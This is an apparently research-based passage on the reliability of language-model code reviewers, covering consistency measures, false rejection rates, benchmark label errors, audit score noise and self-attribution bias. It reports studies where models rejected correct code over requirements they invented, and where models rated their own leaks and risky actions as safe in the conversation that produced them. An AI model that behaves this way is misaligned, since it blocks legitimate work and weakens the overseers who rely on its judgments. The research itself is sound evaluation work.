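The simplest measure is the consistency rate, the share of cases that receive the same verdict when judged twice. To measure it for models that judge code, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, present each case in two separate sessions with the same prompt and settings.

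This rate isn't corrected for chance. A reviewer that approved 90% of programs at random, without reading them, would agree with itself 82% of the time. The rate also depends on the number of runs. If a verdict comes up in 90% of reviews, two runs match 82% of the time but five runs all match only 59% of the time, so a rate based on two runs isn't comparable with one based on five. Atıl and colleagues therefore include the number of runs in the name of their measure, the total agreement rate at N runs. They calculate it separately for the full text and for the answer alone.

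Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance. It compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the scores among the programs:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For numerical scores, a large difference between scores lowers the value more than a small one.

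The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the programs' scores, as opposed to differences between runs of the same program:

ICC = variation between programs ÷ (variation between programs + variation between runs)

It has several versions. One of them, ICC(3,1), leaves out any shift that affects every program equally. The following invented scores for five programs show how far the three measures can diverge:

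| First run | Second run | Consistency rate | Alpha | ICC(3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 5, 3 | 8, 7, 6, 4, 2 | 0% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 7 | 8, 8, 8, 7, 8 | 60% | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 100% | undefined | undefined |

In the top row, every score drops by one point between runs, which doesn't change the ICC and barely changes alpha. But with a pass mark of 7, the third program passes in one run and fails in the other. In the middle row, no score moves by more than a point, but alpha and the ICC are both below zero because the programs' scores are so similar that there is little variation for the runs to agree on. The reviewer in the bottom row gives every program an 8, so its scores are perfectly consistent but useless for telling the programs apart. None of the three measures uses reference labels, so none can show whether a score is right.

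### How much scores and findings changed in tests

*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a pull request comes with evidence that someone tested the change. The tool looks at four levels (the requirement, the whole system, the interfaces between components, and the individual module) and matches the work done at each level with the corresponding kind of test. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the first three levels. A fixed rule decides the module level from the changed files and the names of existing test files.

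They scored 19 pull requests three times each, with the same prompt at temperature zero. The overall score was the same in all three runs for only 5 of the 19 and differed by a full point or more for 10. Across pairs of runs, the verdict on a level differed in 25% of cases. In a separate comparison, the model's verdicts changed in 26% to 39% of reruns, depending on the level, while the rule's verdicts never changed.

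The scale makes these changes larger. The prompt tells the model to assign 1 to 3 points to a level if the test evidence is missing and 7 to 10 if it is present, so switching between those verdicts moves the level's score by at least four points. When Dautovi and Wu took a majority vote of three runs, the share of changed verdicts fell from 21.1% to 17.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in their sample. The results show that large swings can happen at temperature zero, but they come from only 19 pull requests and a small 2025 model, Qwen3-32B, so they don't give the rate for a current model.

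More elaborate reviews can be less consistent than simple ones. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted faults of known severity in working programs and gave each program a reference score from 0 to 5, based on how much work it would need to become usable. They ran three scoring methods five times each on every program in a subset, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. ICE-Score asks for a score in a single prompt. CodeJudge has the model list the faults first, then score the program. CodeVisionary has an agent gather information with tools, then several judge models discuss the program and score it.

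| Method | Alpha between runs | ICC between runs | Alpha with reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| CodeJudge | 0.74 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

Wang and colleagues attribute CodeVisionary's low consistency to its many steps, each of which adds some randomness. This fits the early divergence that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, although CodeVisionary, unlike the other two methods, also uses a discussion between judges. ICE-Score's five runs agreed closely with one another, but the last column, which is at least as important, shows that they hardly agreed with the reference scores.

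A less consistent method can still be worth using. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, CodeVisionary ranked programs better than ICE-Score did. Its rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.49, compared with 0.40 for ICE-Score. Wang and colleagues excluded programs with a reference score of 0 from this comparison. If the extra steps find real faults, running the method several times may be better than switching to a simpler one.

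Each of the three methods had much the same overall result from run to run, because errors on individual programs largely cancelled out. Bjarnason and colleagues found a similar pattern. One of their agents solved 34% of problems on average, and every run was close to that figure, yet it solved 53% at least once in five attempts and only 16% in all five. Published benchmark results can therefore look steady even when the individual verdicts are not. The developer of the booking service has only one codebase, so errors can't cancel out across programs.

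Yes/no items were much steadier in a small test by Raghavendra and colleagues, who have an agent explore the repository and then write weighted criteria. GPT-5 marked 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, five times each. A criterion counted as unstable if any of its five marks differed, which happened with 2% of Claude's criteria and 9% of Qwen's. The researchers attribute this stability to their instruction that each criterion should cover one point and make sense by itself. The two models differ by only seven out of 100, which is weak evidence that stronger models write steadier criteria.

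If unstable criteria occur at random, even a 2% rate means that about a third of lists of 20 criteria contain at least one unstable criterion.

Written findings also change between runs, so a score that depends on them will change too. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* reports that three runs of the same security review on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings.

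*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test for the security company Snyk. It had five configurations of Claude each audit ten small JavaScript projects five times, and compared the findings with those of Snyk's own rule-based scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

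Part of this contrast may come from how they counted findings. A finding matched the scanner's if it named the same type of vulnerability, wherever it was in the code. For the other findings, the same problem reported one line further down counted as new. The models also varied a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort made five extra findings, each of which appeared in at least two runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort made 60, of which 37 appeared only once.

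### Consistent scores that are wrong

Some errors in Snyk's test recurred in every audit of a project. In one project, all 25 audits reported that an attacker could slip commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and returned an empty list, so no attack was possible. In another project, all 25 audits reported a similar fault that the scanner had missed, and this one was probably real. Agreement between runs therefore didn't distinguish the false alarm from the probable fault. On the largest project, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort got the same F1 score in all five audits, 0.40 against the scanner's findings, and each time it missed the places where a user might reach files outside the permitted folder.

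VeeReview also did badly when Dautovi and Wu compared it with human raters. Two raters independently labelled 25 pull requests, then settled their disagreements together with Dautovi, who had built the tool. The researchers had set a target before the study of 80% agreement at every level, but the tool reached only 4% for requirements, 32% for the system, 60% for interfaces and 44% for modules. The module verdicts came from the fixed rule, which never changed its verdict but disagreed with the human labels more than half the time.

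The raters hardly agreed with each other either (Cohen's kappa was 0.154), so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the disagreement was the tool's fault and how much came from a task too vague for anyone to label reliably. Reviewers who score code on a criterion like "architecture" or "maintainability" may face the same problem.

Dautovi and Wu then used the tool to compare 1,454 pull requests by coding agents with the same number by people in the same repositories. At the three levels that the model judged, the agents' pull requests had matching test evidence 16 to 18 percentage points more often. At the level that the rule decided, the gap was 6 points. The agents' pull requests also included tests more often, and 30% of them linked to an issue (a written report of the problem or request), compared with 12% of people's. When Dautovi and Wu adjusted for these differences and for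 size, the gap fell to between 7 and 11 points at the model-judged levels and disappeared at the rule-decided level.

They conclude that the model's verdicts partly reflect how a pull request is presented, because the wording of a description can affect the model but not the rule. The evidence is only suggestive, because the rule covers a different kind of testing from the model and only checks for test files, so agents may have supplied better evidence at the other three levels. If the conclusion is right, a reviewer could reward a well-written description in every run, and repeating the review would not reveal the bias.

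### Showing the model its previous report

Factory made its readiness scores far more consistent by giving the model its previous report on the same repository at the start of each evaluation. Before the change, the score of an unchanged repository varied by 7% on average and by as much as 14.5%. Afterward, the variation fell to 0.6% and stayed there for six weeks across nine test repositories.

Showing the model the verdicts from earlier runs is useful for a customer who wants to follow a repository over time, because the score no longer fluctuates when the code is unchanged. But the runs are no longer independent. The model can repeat the earlier verdicts without checking the code again, so an early mistake can persist.

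To see how large this effect could be, suppose a reviewer judges a pass/fail criterion correctly 90% of the time. Two independent verdicts on the same criterion then differ 18% of the time. If the reviewer instead sees its last verdict, repeats it 95% of the time and judges afresh otherwise, consecutive verdicts differ only 0.9% of the time, but the reviewer is still right 90% of the time. If the first verdict is wrong, there is a 79% chance that the next five are also wrong. Independent runs would probably expose the mistake by the second or third report.

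The invented figures aren't an estimate of Factory's accuracy. Most of its criteria are simple checks, which a model should rarely get wrong. But the fall from 7% to 0.6% would look the same whether the previous reports were right or wrong. The previous report could also make the model slow to register a real change, such as the removal of a test suite. To help settle this, Factory could evaluate some repositories without the previous report and have people check any differences. It could also make known changes to a repository and see whether the next report includes them.

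### The noise in a weighted total

The booking service's total of 7.45 combines six segment scores, and the noise in each of them carries over to the total. Suppose that each segment score has a standard deviation of 1 between runs, which means that about two-thirds of repeated scores lie within a point of the segment's average. If every segment has the same standard deviation σ, and any two segments' errors have the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is:

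Var(S) = σ² × [Σw² + ρ × (1 − Σw²)]

Σw² is the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.195 for the six weights in the audit. If the segment errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the total is √0.195, or 0.44. The total varies less than any one segment's score because a harsh score on one segment often offsets a generous score on another.

The errors may be correlated, though. Because of the halo effect, a serious fault that the model notices early in one run may lower all six scores. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the total is √0.678, or 0.82, nearly twice as large as with independent errors. Dividing the audit into segments then removes much less of the noise.

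Comparing two audits adds the noise of both. At the usual 95% level, a difference counts as distinguishable from noise if it is larger than 1.96 × √2 times the standard deviation of one total:

| Segment errors | Standard deviation of one total | Difference needed between two single audits | Difference needed between two averages of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.44 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Correlated at 0.6 | 0.82 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

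The standard deviation of 1 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In Dautovi and Wu's test, the highest and lowest scores from three runs differed by at least a point about half the time, which corresponds very roughly to a standard deviation of 0.6 for the overall score. That estimate lies between the two figures in the table, although Dautovi and Wu's scores come from a different scheme. The developer can measure the standard deviation instead of assuming it by running the audit five times on unchanged code, in a new session each time.

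Suppose the developer fixes the flaw that lets customers read each other's bookings, and the security score rises from 2 to 9. Security has a weight of 0.20, so the total rises by 1.4 points. That is just enough to distinguish from noise if the errors are independent, but well short of the 2.3 points needed if they are correlated. The security score rises by seven points, well above the 2.8 needed for a single segment. The effect of one repair is therefore easier to detect in the segment score than in the total.

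Averaging several audits divides the noise by the square root of their number, so five audits cut it to 45% of its original size. Small differences take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes 9 runs of each, and a one-point difference takes 36. The two booking services had totals of 7.45 and 7.20. By the same calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the developer would need 49 audits of each service if the errors are independent and 171 if they are correlated.

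These figures hold only if the audits are independent. Five audits that each start from the previous report, as in Factory's method, may contain little more information than one.

Averaging also does nothing about bias, which is an error that recurs in every run. If b is the bias in the total and n is the number of audits, the typical error of the average is:

√(SD² ÷ n + b²)

Averaging several audits reduces the random variation in the score but not the reviewer's bias. If the standard deviation is 0.82 and the scores are one point too high on average, the typical error is 1.30 for one audit, 1.07 for the average of five and 1.00 for the average of a hundred.

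When the developer compares two versions of the same service, a constant bias cancels out because both totals are too high by the same amount, but a bias that depends on something that changed between the versions does not. If the reviewer gives higher scores for good presentation and the developer has rewritten the documentation along with the code, part of the rise in the score may come from the new text. Averaging more audits would then make that part look like a real improvement in the code.

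## How often correct code is rejected and faulty code is passed

Testing whether a reviewer is too strict or too lenient requires programs with reliable reference labels. For short programs with a complete written requirement, language models reject correct code much more often than they approve faulty code. On real pull requests, they miss most known defects.

### Five older models and a stricter prompt

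Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on more than 700 pairs of short Python programs. In each pair, one program meets a written requirement and the other doesn't. The pairs come from HumanEval, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) and QuixBugs, which are public collections of exercises. Each model saw the requirement and one program at a time, and had to judge, without running the program, whether it met the requirement.

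Jin and Chen varied how much the reviewer had to write. The verdict-only prompt asked for a yes or a no. The explanation prompt also asked for a short reason. The explain-and-fix prompt asked for a verdict, then an explanation of any "no", then a corrected program. On HumanEval, the models rejected these shares of the correct programs:

| Reviewer model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
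|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

With the explain-and-fix prompt, GPT-4o approved none of HumanEval's 164 faulty programs, down from four, but it rejected 120 correct programs, up from 43. Asking only for an explanation had a less consistent effect, and two of the models rejected slightly fewer correct programs when they had to give a reason.

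Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input that would make it fail. In another 14% it added a requirement, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early, and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A reviewer would be adding a requirement if, for example, it rejected a correct function in the booking service for not converting currencies, when the function was only required to add up the prices in a list of bookings.

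Some explanations contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen found 61 such cases for GPT-4o, and in 93% of them the model rejected the program and then explained why it was fine. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly did the opposite, approving programs and then describing a defect in them.

All these rates are accurate only if the programs labelled correct really are correct. Jin and Chen list this assumption among the limitations of their study, and it turned out to matter a lot.

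### The replication and its audit of the labels

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models from six companies on the same programs and prompts in November 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM 5.3 Flash, GPT-6 Luna, MiMo V2.6 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Farrag also added Java translations of the HumanEval programs and checked the labels.

The checks in the MBPP tests never ran, because each test put its three checks inside a function that it never called. Every MBPP program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 of the faulty ones. Once Farrag called the checks, all the faulty programs failed, but so did 26 of the 533 programs labelled correct.

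The 533 MBPP pairs also cover only 91 different exercises, so one bad reference program can count against a reviewer several times. Eight reference programs that failed stronger tests appeared 46 times in the benchmark. Of the 528 distinct faulty programs, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which reviewers were told in their prompts to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of these were copies of apparently correct programs, so a reviewer that followed its instructions and approved them would have been marked wrong.

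Farrag corrected the labels in two stages. The first stage removed every program whose label disagreed with the strongest public tests, along with any program those tests couldn't assess. This produced the audited labels, with 424 correct and 612 faulty programs. Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the programs reviewers had rejected, and compared the results with the written requirements. This produced the adjudicated labels and exposed defects in 79 of the 424 programs labelled correct. One MBPP exercise asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. For 7, the reference program returns 6, although 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7.

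The false-rejection rate fell at each step:

| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

With the adjudicated labels, the newer models approved 1.0% of faulty programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

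Many of the apparent false rejections were justified. In 406 cases under the explain-and-fix prompt, one of the six models rejected a program from the audited correct set and supplied a usable fix. The program turned out to be defective in 285 of these cases.

The rates of 3.7% and 5.9% may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly among rejected programs. A defective program that every reviewer approved could still be in the correct set, where its approvals count as right. The rates also depend on whether a program counts as defective if it fails only at a numeric limit, for example when a number is too large for Java's standard integer type. If these programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

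The averages combine very different rates from individual models. With the audited labels and the explain-and-fix prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Farrag separately tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### How much was the benchmark and how much the models

The second row of the table keeps the original labels but changes the reviewers. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, changing the reviewers accounts for 40 of the 55 percentage points between 60.7% and 5.9%, and correcting the labels accounts for most of the rest. These shares are approximate because the audited and adjudicated rows also include the Java programs and use slightly different scoring.

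Changing the reviewers cut the rate to a third, and correcting the labels then cut the remaining rate to less than a third, so in proportion the labels matter at least as much. When a model notices a defect in code that was wrongly labelled correct, this is recorded as an error, and such cases can make up most of a good reviewer's recorded errors.

Bad labels can't fully explain the original result, however, and the older models were far too strict. Suppose a quarter of the programs labelled correct were defective, which is more than Farrag's 79 out of 424, and the older models rejected every one of them. To reach an overall rejection rate of 60.7%, they must still have rejected 48% of the programs that really were correct.

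Improvements in the models are the most plausible reason the newer reviewers did better, especially as stronger models also did better within Farrag's own tests. But Farrag also used a different system prompt and the providers' default temperature instead of zero, so the study can't isolate the effect of the newer models.

Asking for an explanation and a fix increased false rejections by a similar proportion in both studies: by a factor of 1.45 in Jin and Chen's and 1.37 to 1.51 in Farrag's (before adjudication, depending on the scoring). Because the newer models start from a lower rate, the same proportional rise produces far fewer extra rejections.

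### What the fixes and test results add

An explanation and a fix are more useful to a developer than a rejection alone. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model traced the inputs 35 and 21 through the code, showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same numbers, and proposed a change that returned the right answer, 7.

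When the reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed its tests, compared with 85.1% for the programs with the strongest tests. According to model judges, 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted fault. The judges had also detected all 30 explanations that Farrag had rewritten to blame the wrong line, but no human checked their assessments.

Fixes to correct code are riskier because they can break it. Of 121 fixes to programs that still counted as correct after adjudication, 35 failed the tests or didn't run.

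Jin and Chen used the fixes to catch false rejections. Their filter runs the original program and the proposed fix on the available tests and on extra inputs that another model generates. If the original passes and the fix either fails or passes with the same outputs, the filter changes the verdict to "yes". If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail on the generated inputs, the filter uses the benchmark's own tests instead and may have the reviewer judge again.

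In their study, the filter lowered average false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval. In Farrag's replication, false rejection started lower, and the filter reduced it from 12.5% to 8.6% on the audited Python programs while raising false acceptance from 0.8% to 1.2%. The filter worked about as well with the examples printed in the requirement as with the benchmark's hidden tests.

The filter also revealed more faulty code that had been labelled correct. In 82 of the rejections that it kept, the fix and the reference program, which was labelled correct, gave different outputs on some generated input. Farrag found that the fix matched the requirement in 57 of these cases and the reference program did in only two. A filter that relies on weak tests would be more likely to overrule a reviewer that had found a real defect. New features often lack good tests, so the filter may be least reliable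 on the code that developers most want reviewed.

Farrag also ran each requirement's examples on the program and showed the reviewer the results. With the audited labels, this lowered false rejection by 1.5 percentage points. With the adjudicated labels, the reduction was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, probably because the remaining disputes mostly concern inputs the examples don't cover, such as negative numbers or unusual text.

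Letting the model run code didn't solve the problem either. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review the audited HumanEval programs. It approved none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18.2%. Some of these rejections may have been justified, because this test used the audited labels. But according to the session logs, Codex ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which can show that the fix works but doesn't test whether the original was faulty.

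### Twelve models on hardware designs

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found the same imbalance in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, each with one specification, and simulation confirmed every label. In 97 pairs, the faulty module is a real mistake by a code-writing model that wasn't among the reviewers, so no reviewer judged its own work. Twelve models reviewed one module at a time without running it. Six of them show the range:

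| Reviewer model | Correct modules rejected | Faulty modules approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the twelve models to approve more than 3.5% of the faulty modules. GPT-4.1 rejected most of the modules it reviewed, so its low rate of missed faults does not make it one of the best reviewers.

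Mahmud read the false rejections and found reasons similar to those Jin and Chen found. Some models rejected code for breaking invented requirements about timing or coding conventions, and others misapplied the rules of the language. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier on the grounds that a shifted 4-bit number would lose its upper bits, but Verilog widens the number to 8 bits in that context.

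Mahmud had three models judge each module five times and took the majority verdict, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. All five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, so most of the mistakes recurred.

Several weaker models did better when they had to trace a circuit's behaviour before giving a verdict. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason afterwards, and in 15 reviews a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. With the new order, GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, although its false acceptances rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Asking for the trace after the verdict had no benefit on average in the three models that Mahmud tested this way. Jin and Chen's prompts also put the verdict first, which may be partly why explanations didn't make their older models more accurate. Models that reason privately before they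 answer gained little from the new order.

Mahmud's results also suggest that Farrag's false-acceptance rate of 1% may be too low for real mistakes, because many of the faults in Jin and Chen's pairs were planted. On 42 hardware designs, the reviewers in Mahmud's study missed 5.6% of the real mistakes made by models and 1.8% of artificial ones, such as a swapped operator. A swapped operator is often visible in a single line, while a model's own mistake sits in code that otherwise looks plausible.

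Some of the hardware labels were also wrong. Mahmud removed six pairs in which the module labelled faulty failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those pairs had accounted for half of the apparent missed faults.

### What the rates mean for 100 submissions

A low false-rejection rate can still produce many false alarms, because most submissions are usually correct. Suppose a team submits 100 programs, of which 90 are correct and 10 are faulty. If the reviewer rejects a share r of the correct programs and approves a share a of the faulty ones, the share of its rejections that are wrong is:

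90r ÷ (90r + 10(1 − a))

With Farrag's adjudicated rates and GPT-4.1's rates on hardware, the results are:

| False-rejection rate | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (verdict only) | 3.3 | 9.9 | 25% |
| 5.9% (explanation and fix) | 5.3 | 9.9 | 35% |
| 59% (GPT-4.1 on hardware) | 53.1 | 9.8 | 84% |

All three reviewers catch nearly every faulty program, but a developer who investigates the rejections wastes a quarter of the effort with the first reviewer and more than four-fifths with the last. Asking for an explanation and a fix adds two false alarms per 100 submissions, but Farrag estimates that it also gives the developer about nine fixes that pass the tests. This is worthwhile if someone reads the reviews, but not if an automatic gate uses only the verdict.

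The share of rejections that are wrong also depends on how much of the code is faulty. If 30 of the 100 programs are faulty and the reviewer rejects 3.7% of the correct ones, 8% of its rejections are wrong. If one program is faulty, 79% are wrong, even though the reviewer is just as accurate.

### Real pull requests

The exercises and hardware modules are short, and their requirements describe everything the code should do. A pull request may change dozens of files, and its description may leave out many important requirements. Three benchmarks from 2026 test models on pull requests, and each defines a defect differently.

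*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 pull requests and tested eight models on 100 of them, counting how many of the issues raised by human reviewers each model also raised. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,269 reviews through several rounds of comments and revisions. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) started from known bugs in eleven Python projects, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and tested nine systems on 174 of these pull requests.

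| Benchmark | What the reviewer has to find | Share found | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Issues that human reviewers raised | 21% to 31% | Kappa of 0.75 on 30 comments |
| Zheng and colleagues | Defects raised during several rounds of review | 34% to 63% | Weighted kappa of 0.73 on a tenth of the comments |
| Pereira and colleagues | A bug that came to light later | 7% to 34% | Same label as most of three experts on 72% of 60 comments |

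In Zheng and colleagues' test, the models could read the earlier discussion of the pull request, which probably explains part of their higher scores. Between 46% and 63% of the defects the models reported matched one in the benchmark.

Kumar's figures come from models that saw only the changes and a short summary. These models did worse when Kumar added extracts from the surrounding code and tests, whereas OpenAI found that access to the repository helped its reviewer. This may be because OpenAI's model could choose which files to open and could run code, while Kumar's models received fixed extracts and had no tools.

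A low score on Kumar's benchmark doesn't prove that people would do better, because human reviewers notice different things and Kumar didn't measure how many of the issues a second person would have found. The prompt also asked for only four to six issues per pull request, which limits the score when people raised more. False alarms are easier to interpret, and between 19% and 42% of the models' comments, averaged over the different amounts of context, made false claims or referred to code that the model hadn't seen.

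The bugs in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark are harder to find than average, because each had got past the project's own reviewers and tests. One change to Django, for example, could cause a crash when a developer removed a database index on columns that also had a uniqueness rule. The two best systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs, and nearly half of the most severe ones, after criticising and revising their own reviews. Neither could run code or search the repository, so a current coding agent may do better.

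Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1% of the bugs, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that rated it by the usefulness of its comments could easily overestimate how many bugs it catches.

In all three benchmarks, another language model decides whether a comment matches a known issue, so the judge's mistakes affect the results. Kumar's check covered only 30 of the judge's decisions, and 25 of them matched decisions made independently with the same rubric. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. A second judge model agreed with the first on 79% of 127 comments.

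Pereira and colleagues asked three experienced developers to label each of 60 comments as identifying the known bug, making another valid point, or being noise. Pairs of developers agreed on only 48% to 75% of the comments, so the judge's 72% agreement with the majority is about as good as a person's. But the judges differed widely on usefulness, with one rating 96% of GPT-5-mini's first-draft comments useful and another only 37%. Their estimates of the share of known bugs those comments found ranged only from 21% to 26%, so the detection rates are more dependable than the usefulness scores.

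Approval is therefore much weaker evidence that code is correct for a pull request than for a short exercise. Suppose again that 10 of 100 submissions are faulty. At Farrag's verdict-only rates, about one in 900 approved programs is faulty. If the submissions are pull requests, and the reviewer finds only a third of the faulty ones but rejects no correct ones, it approves about 97, of which nearly seven are faulty. An approved pull request then has about a 7% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% before review.

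## Reviewing code in the conversation that produced it

The agent that built the booking service gave it an 8 in the same conversation where it had written the code. If the developer had pasted the same code into a new session, the score might have been lower. Self-attribution bias is a more favourable rating of the same code when the conversation makes it look like the reviewer's own earlier output. To measure it, a tester has one model rate each program in both settings, then averages the difference over many programs:

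bias = score in the original conversation − score in a new session

The code is identical both times, so its quality and style can't explain the difference. This separates self-attribution bias from self-preference, a reviewer's tendency to favour its own output more than the quality justifies. Tests of self-preference compare different pieces of code, and a strong model may rate its own code higher because that code is better.

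### The same patch in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this on SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, to make wrong solutions common. A model received a report and the relevant files and wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) in a single attempt. It then rated the patch's correctness from 0 to 10, where 9 or 10 meant the patch should pass all the tests. The reference labels came from the projects' tests.

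The conditions differed in where the patch appeared. A turn is one message in a conversation, from either the user or the model. The last column gives the AUROC when GPT-5 rated its own patches:

| Condition | Where the patch appears | Equivalent for the booking service | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's message, in a new conversation | The developer pastes the code into a new session | 0.99 |
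| Previous turn | In an earlier reply from the model | The developer asks for a score once the agent has finished | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the reply that also gives the score | The developer asks the agent to build the service and rate it | 0.89 |

In a fresh context, GPT-5 ranked the faulty patch above the correct one in about 1 in 100 pairs. This rose to 8 in 100 when the patch was in the previous turn and 11 in 100 when it was in the same turn.

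The ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones less well because those of incorrect patches rose most. This may be partly because correct patches already score near the top of the scale and have little room to rise. A higher pass mark can't restore the gap between the scores. For example, the booking service's sound payment code and faulty cancellation code might score 8 and 4 in a new session but 9 and 8 in the original conversation. With only one point between them, ordinary variation between runs could reverse their order.

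Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2024 or 2025. Every model showed the bias in some tests, though some models did not show it in all of them. The models also approved risky patches more readily in the conversation that had produced them.

Individual ratings sometimes shifted much more than the averages. In a simulated office where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier account of the work, gives a milder example in which models made to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they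 judged it in isolation.

These conversations were short, each with one patch and one rating. The booking agent had exchanged many messages with the developer before it gave its score, and coding tools often replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long or summarized conversations, so the bias in a real audit could be larger or smaller than the bias they measured.

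### Saying who wrote the code

In fresh contexts, Khullar and colleagues used prompts that attributed an insecure patch to the reviewing model itself, to another model or to nobody. The attribution had little effect, and a model's average risk ratings under the three prompts were typically within half a point of one another. When the same model rated a patch in the conversation where it had written the patch, its risk ratings fell well below that range.

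The phrase "made by another engineer", which OpenAI's review prompt uses to describe a change, therefore probably contributes little to the prompt's effect. Opening a new session is likely to reduce leniency in the rating more than naming a different author does.

Anthropic tests how stated authorship affects its own models' grading. In April 2026, it had several Claude models grade records of an AI agent's work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. The prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another company's model. A small Claude model that wasn't among the graders had actually produced them all, so no grader could favour its own work by recognising it. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded more leniently when the prompt named Claude as the author, especially if the instructions also reminded it that it was Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference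 was under 0.2 points out of 10.

The effect hasn't disappeared in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a clear bias of about 0.1 points, the first since Claude Opus 4.7. A shift this small would hardly matter in a code audit, but the test changes only the stated author, which also had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. A model could therefore do well on the test and still be lenient in the conversation where it wrote the code.

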